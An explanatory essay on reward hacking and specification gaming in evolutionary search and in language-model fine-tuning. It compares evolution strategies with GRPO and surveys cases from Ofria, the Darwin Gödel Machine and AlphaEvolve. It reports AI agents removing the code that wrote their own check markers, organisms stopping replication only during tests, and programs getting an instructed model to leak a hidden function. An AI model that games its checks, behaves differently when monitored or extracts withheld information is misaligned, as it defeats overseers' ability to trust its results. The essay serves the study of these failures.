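A measure that is accurate in the test can still mislead if candidates behave differently elsewhere. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. Some networks scored well with almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected, because food and poison always alternated and a network only had to reverse its last response. Randomising the order solved the problem. In another experiment, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that distinguished two signals perfectly, but only on one particular chip and at the temperature of his laboratory.

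Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the subject of safety limits, because he used selection to enforce one. He was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete, cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation separately from this advantage, so he tried to stop replication rates from rising.

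After every mutation, his system paused to time how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest. Like the rule that discarded every robot that entered the hazard, this rule removed any candidate that broke the limit during the test.

Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The system deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so it kept those that did not replicate during the test. These mutants then replicated at full speed in the population, where the inputs were different. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but the organisms did not need to plan this. A mutation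 that stopped replication on the test inputs protected its carriers from deletion, and their descendants inherited it, as with the robots in the camera's blind spot.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so the organisms could no longer recognise the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster in the population.

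This worked because the system tested an organism only after a mutation, so exact copies of a survivor did not face the test again. Suppose that performing the task half the time makes a lineage grow 25% faster per generation. The test halves the expected number of survivors once, but after four generations the lineage is expected to be about 1.2 times as large as its unmutated relatives (0.5 × 1.25⁴). Repeating the test ten times would cut this organism's chance of passing to about 0.1%, but one that performed the task 5% of the time would still have about a 60% chance of passing all ten.

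Ofria's successful fix tracked replication rates along each lineage instead of in a separate test, and eliminated in real time any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The account omits the number of populations and generations involved, so it shows that selection can defeat a separate test, but not how quickly or reliably this happens.

Monitoring candidates in normal operation was harmless in Ofria's experiment, but it could be dangerous with robots, because selection can penalise a harmful action only after a robot has taken it. Lehman suspects that evolution cannot explore safely without some human oversight, because somebody has to say what counts as a catastrophe. He mentions the possibility of using human interventions to train a model that blocks unsafe actions. This model would be another action filter, and it could miss hazards that never came up in training.

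### Programs that language models evolve

Many recent systems evolve whole programs much as Eureka evolves rewards, with a language model rewriting the better-scoring ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, which are programs that direct a language model to edit software. Each selected agent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, which the system scores on coding tasks and adds to an archive of possible parents.

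In one run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from inventing tool use. The model sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as plain text without running anything. To detect this, the system put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that it had imitated a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 for avoiding such imitations, and could reach 2 if the model also used tools in every call. The system averaged the scores over three tasks.

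After 150 iterations, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented tool calls from the output. Another had reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check no longer worked. Selecting by score alone would have favoured the agent that did not solve the problem.

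Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents. They report that such hacks were more frequent without this precaution, but do not say by how much. Hiding the functions did not prevent every hack because the functions relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. A candidate could therefore change the evidence used to test it, as with GenProg's answer files.

Selection on a benchmark can also produce real progress. In the main experiment, the share of tasks that the best agent solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues then tested that agent on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages that they had not used to select it. The agent solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. But they caution that if the benchmarks do not capture properties such as safety, the process could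 amplify misalignment over successive generations.

### AlphaEvolve and its verifiers

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves programs with a language model and scores them with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports applying it to 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup. For example, some verifiers checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, so a function could pass and still be negative between those points.

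In one experiment, the evolved programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 units for a correct guess, lost 1 each time it looked up a value of the function, and lost 10 each time it put a simple question to a language model that had been given the function. The researchers used a very cheap model because scoring each program took hundreds of questions. They had instructed it never to reveal the function, but certain phrasings made it include the formula in its answer. The best programs became faster and faster at getting the model to reveal the function. The researchers then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no". This helped, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, which made the scores noisy.

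In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that covers an n-by-n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. The instructions asked for a method that works for every n, but the researchers scored programs only on perfect squares such as 16, 25 and 36. The evolved program was optimal for all perfect squares and inconsistent for other values. The researchers could see this difference because they had chosen the test values themselves and checked other values afterwards.

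In mathematics, researchers can often check the final result more strictly than they could check every candidate. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes recalculating the final bound in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors that the search might have exploited. A robot's policy is harder to check this way because nobody can list all the situations that affect its behaviour.

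Designers can also prevent the evolved program from changing how it is measured. In *Progress over Points* (2025), programs compete to train a language model quickly, and the evaluator replaces each program's measure of error with its own. This rules out trivial measures that any model would satisfy, but it also rules out real improvements to that part of the code. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends allowing only limited edits, because reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when a language model could rewrite whole files.

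These precautions do not help if the evaluator never checks a limit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. One program kept everything because the evaluator did not check whether the selection fitted the memory budget. The researchers added the check and repeated the test.

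### How often does this happen?

The anecdotes show that these failures can occur but not how common they are, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best ones, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Some of the surprises were legitimate solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, and they suggest a survey to measure how often surprises happen.

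Published papers, by contrast, probably underreport these failures. In the usual routine Lehman describes, an intuitive fitness function produces something absurd and the researcher patches it, sometimes several times before the real experiment begins. Because these failures look like the researcher's own mistakes, papers often leave them out and report only the final fitness function. Researchers also notice a creature falling over more easily than a policy doing slightly worse at something nobody measured.

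Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring how often selection favours a proxy, because they logged all 600 of their runs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, they tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs for each combination, and examined the winning programs. Three of the five scoring functions accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

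The largest effect was in a task where programs had to schedule 300 database transactions. The best program from one method scored 5.06 times as high as the best from independent sampling, in which a language model writes each program from scratch, but it had scheduled only three of the transactions. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same danger and uses a second AI agent to inspect each candidate's code, so that programs the agent identifies as hacks cannot become parents.

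A faulty scoring function did not always lead to an exploit. With another of the three methods, the winners of all 40 runs on the same task scheduled every transaction. Oved and colleagues report that removing exploits lowered the result in three of the 15 combinations of task and method, across two tasks. In a third task, they had filtered out incomplete programs from the start. Without that filter, an incomplete program would have won with all three methods.

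Five tasks are too few to estimate a general rate, and the audit could find only the exploits its checks covered. In a task about sending data across a network at low cost, some programs delivered everything but supplied false data about the network, so the simulator calculated only a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning these programs gave the same low cost. The researchers detected the exploit only by comparing each program's version of the network with the real one.

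## Evolution strategies and reward hacking in language models

Many of the exploits in the previous section came from methods that choose candidates by their scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless claim in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that an evolution strategy is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning when it trains language models. The researchers, from Cognizant AI Lab and three universities, developed the method they were testing. They released the paper in September 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

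The evolution strategy replaces reinforcement learning here rather than constraining it. Both methods maximise the reward the designers supply, and neither applies a limit unless the designers add one. If the evolution strategy does exploit faulty rewards less often, the reason must be how it searches.

### Updating a language model without gradients

Qiu and colleagues start with a model that can already answer questions and train it further on one task. They use a version of Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy, adding random noise to every weight. In each round, N noisy copies of the model answer the training prompts. A copy always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so its answers involve no further chance. The algorithm turns the copies' rewards into z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If copy n has the weights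 θ + σεₙ and the z-score Zₙ, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σₙ Zₙ εₙ

Here α also includes the factor 1/σ from the original update.

Suppose a model has only two weights, (0.50, −0.20), with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The reward is minus the number of surplus characters in the answer.

| Copy | Noise ε | Weights tested | Reward | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.60, −0.15) | −20 | +1 |
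| 2 | (−1, 1) | (0.40, −0.10) | −60 | −1 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | (0.55, −0.30) | −20 | +1 |
| 4 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.45, −0.25) | −60 | −1 |

The weighted average of the noise is (0.75, −0.25). Multiplying it by α and adding the result to the original weights gives new weights of (0.5375, −0.2125), which none of the four copies had.

A real model has billions of weights, so storing every copy would take too much memory. Instead, the software stores only the random seed for each copy and uses it to regenerate the noise. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues also reduce the computation needed by using noise with a simpler, low-rank structure.

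Earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks, whereas Qiu and colleagues used 30. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that even two copies could work with a right-or-wrong reward once they stopped using z-scores. With two copies, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so a tiny difference in reward has the same effect as a large one.

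### Comparisons of accuracy

Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy mainly with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a gradient method that many developers use for language models. GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. GRPO explores by sampling different tokens, while the evolution strategy explores by changing the weights.

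The first test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the evolution strategy was more accurate than every gradient method the researchers tried. On a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, it reached 60.5%, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative.

Independent researchers have not found such a clear advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight combinations, by about four percentage points or less in six and by 22 in the seventh, which was Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B. Qiu and colleagues also tested that combination, and the two groups got similar results for the evolution strategy, 16.8% for Qiu and colleagues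 and 15.2% for Abdi and colleagues. But GRPO reached 37.6% in Abdi and colleagues' experiment and at most 14.9% in Qiu and colleagues', so for this model the disagreement comes from how well GRPO worked.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer model with 4 billion parameters. After 300 rounds, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

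Together, these studies suggest that the evolution strategy can compete with GRPO, and that which method performs better depends on the model and settings. Neither independent comparison included the conciseness task on which Qiu and colleagues base their claim about reward hacking.

### The conciseness experiment

For this task, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. Each prompt came with a reference answer, the shortest correct one, and the reward was

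R = −|length of the answer − length of the reference answer|

The reward depends only on length. If the prompt is "Name one primary color" and the reference answer is "Red", "Red" and "###" both receive 0, while "Blue" receives −1.

The training set had only two prompts, a sum and a question about whether penguins can fly. The researchers then tested the models on eight other short questions. They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 rounds. GRPO used 30 answers per prompt, and the evolution strategy used 30 copies of the model.

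They also used KL divergence to measure how far each model's answers had moved from the original model's. During GRPO training, they subtracted a penalty of β times this divergence, trying β = 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1. The evolution strategy had no such penalty.

With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of meaningless symbols, which Qiu and colleagues counted as reward hacking. They saw none with larger penalties, and none with the evolution strategy. These are the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85, on a scale where 0 means 2,000 characters from the reference length and 1 means an exact match:

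| Method | Reward | Average error in length, in characters | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
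| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

The error in length results from the reward scale. At similar rewards of 0.911 and 0.919, the evolution strategy's models had moved about half as far from the original model as GRPO's. The evolution strategy was also more consistent between runs. Qiu and colleagues put GRPO's standard deviation at 15.5 times the evolution strategy's, but that figure matches the ratio of GRPO's standard deviation in its most variable setting to the evolution strategy's in its least variable one. The ratio of their average standard deviations is about 9.

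The figures for the first two rows exclude the models that hacked the reward, and Qiu and colleagues do not report how many there were in their results. We therefore cannot tell whether GRPO hacked in one run out of four or in three, or how much reward the hacked models earned. Qiu and colleagues stress that the evolution strategy avoided hacking while earning a reward comparable to that of GRPO runs with little or no penalty, but they compare it only with the GRPO models that did not hack.

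Hacks that produce meaningless symbols are also easy to spot. A model that learned to answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France would lose only one point, and its answer would look normal. Qiu and colleagues used KL divergence as a stand-in for whether the model could still answer questions, and reported that the two correlate strongly. However, a measurement on eight simple questions covers very little of what a language model does.

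A small penalty stopped the visible hacking in GRPO. The evolution strategy's practical advantage in this experiment was that it required no search for the right β. The forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, which discusses the paper's first version, mentions a couple of hacked answers from the evolution strategy too, but the paper's February 2026 version reports none.

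### Optimising a whole region of weights

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The main one is that an evolution strategy optimises the average reward of many noisy copies of a model, while reinforcement learning optimises a single model. If a hack depends on precise weights, most nearby copies will fail to reproduce it, and their low rewards will move the search away from it.

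Suppose an honest model and all its noisy copies get a reward of 0.9. A hacked model gets 1.0, but a copy that loses the hack gets only 0.4. If half the copies lose it, their average is 0.7 and the evolution strategy favors the honest model. If only one copy in ten loses it, the average is 0.94 and the strategy favors the hack. The explanation therefore works only if hacks are more fragile than honest solutions.

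Lehman and colleagues' experiments with a toy landscape and a walking task showed that averaging affects which policies the search finds, but they did not show that reward hacks are fragile. Commenters on the forum post also questioned whether hacks are fragile. One argued that an evolution strategy should hack just as much because it only estimates the gradient of the same expected reward. The commenter later accepted that with larger noise it optimises a smoothed version of the reward, but saw no reason why hacks in general should be more sensitive to noise.

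The policy that exploited the fault in Q*bert is a clear counterexample, because it came from an evolution strategy. In language models, a habit of replying with a single symbol might also survive a lot of noise, because it requires much less of the network than a correct answer does.

Researchers could test the explanation by adding noise to GRPO-trained models that hack the reward and to models that don't, then comparing how much reward each loses. They could also run the evolution strategy with less and less noise, which should bring the hacking back. Qiu and colleagues tried three noise levels in the conciseness task, but they changed the learning rate α along with σ, so their effects are hard to separate. They describe their broader explanation, that noise smooths a jagged reward, as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

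Their other reason is that GRPO explores by adding randomness at every token, so it has many chances to produce meaningless symbols that happen to earn a high reward. Suppose such an answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If every round used both training prompts, GRPO would sample 60,000 answers in a run, and about 60 of them would be of this kind. A copy in the evolution strategy always gives its most probable answer, so it would produce the symbols only if the noise made them the most probable answer.

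This could delay a hack, but it would not stop the search from moving towards one after finding it. If one copy out of 30 hacks the reward and the others all score the same, its z-score is about 5.4 and the others' are about −0.19. With α equal to half of σ, as in the experiment, the update moves the model about 9% of the way towards the hacked copy. If this makes the hack more common among the next 30 copies, the search will continue in that direction.

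### Were the updates simply smaller?

The evolution strategy moved the model's weights much further than GRPO did, so the simpler explanation, that it changed the model less, doesn't hold for the weights. Hoy and colleagues found that it moved them 87 to 107 times as far, and Abdi and colleagues found a difference of about 1,000 times.

Hoy and colleagues trace most of this movement to a random walk. In a direction that does not affect the reward, the z-scores have nothing to do with the noise, so each round adds a random step with variance α²/N. Over T rounds and d weights, the squared distance from the starting point grows to about

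α² · d · T / N

In their experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, so random drift accounts for almost all of the distance. The weights trained with GRPO had moved only 1.00 and 1.84.

The noisy copies are also far from the central model, at a distance of σ√d, or about 95 in this experiment. The evolution strategy therefore averages the reward over a region much wider than GRPO's entire update. This makes it more plausible that averaging could hide a hack that requires a small, precise change, but Hoy and colleagues did not test any hacks.

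A more serious alternative explanation is that the evolution strategy optimized the reward less effectively. A model that answered every test question in the conciseness task with a single symbol would miss the reference lengths by about two characters on average and score 0.999. The best evolution-strategy setting scored 0.919, so hacking could still have raised the score substantially. These scores come from questions outside the training set, and the models may have done better on the two training prompts. Even so, a method that has not yet reached the highest rewards may not have found the hack.

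Qiu and colleagues partly addressed this by training GRPO with lower learning rates. This reduced both its reward and its KL divergence, but the evolution strategy still offered better combinations of the two, so slowing GRPO down does not reproduce the evolution strategy's results. However, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor guide to how strongly different methods optimise. A better test would be to train both methods to the same reward, keep models that hacked the reward in the results, and count the wrong answers.

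### What the model forgets

Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained with an evolution strategy are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the original model. They did not test this in the conciseness experiment, and evidence about other abilities is mixed.

Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the decline to the evolution strategy's large changes to nearly every weight.

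Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, with no KL penalty. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

They also measured how training on one task changed the model's answers on the others. On Countdown, the evolution strategy changed the model less than GRPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding. But when the model trained on mathematics, its answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 with the evolution strategy and by only 0.01 with GRPO. Across three random seeds, the average drift on other tasks was 53% of the drift on the trained task for the evolution strategy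 and 23% for GRPO, though the figures varied widely between seeds. A low divergence on the trained task therefore doesn't rule out larger changes on other tasks.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that large weight changes cause forgetting. It reports that models largely keep their other abilities under suitable settings, and attributes the earlier losses to overfitting on the training examples. It also finds that a small subset of the larger weight changes produces the task gains, which is consistent with Hoy and colleagues' random walk. Training time also matters, since 300 rounds per task badly damaged performance on earlier tasks in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, while 100 rounds left it fairly stable.

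None of these benchmarks measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A model could keep its general knowledge but stop refusing them, or the reverse, so the claim about guardrails needs a separate test.

### Rewards with more serious faults

A checker that accepts some wrong answers is more worrying than a length reward that ignores meaning, because the length reward is obviously flawed and designers would rarely use it alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO using such a checker. Over 20 rounds, the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened with all five random seeds.

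No published study appears to have run an evolution strategy on a reward like this, and there is reason to doubt that averaging over noisy copies would help. Before GRPO training, the model already gave wrong answers that the checker accepted about 39% of the time. Many of its noisy copies would presumably do the same, so the hack would not be confined to a few precise weight settings. Copies that hacked more often would score higher, and the update would move the model's weights towards theirs.

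The forum post suggests trying the method in an environment that OpenAI has used to study reward hacking. Such a trial would need models of several sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three gradient methods on an exploitable reward for models that process images and text. With 2 billion parameters, GRPO resisted hacking far better than DAPO and RLOO, but with 8 billion, DAPO did about as well as GRPO. Model size could also affect how GRPO compares with the evolution strategy, and Qiu and colleagues ran the conciseness experiment on only one model.

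Qiu and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, using evolution strategies to explore and reinforcement learning to exploit what they find. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* runs GRPO first and the evolution strategy afterwards, because GRPO is better at getting a single answer right and the evolution strategy is better at finding a correct answer within several attempts. With a faulty reward, either order could undo the advantage that Qiu and colleagues report. GRPO could find the hack after the evolution strategy had avoided it, or find it first, so that the evolution strategy starts from a model that already uses it.
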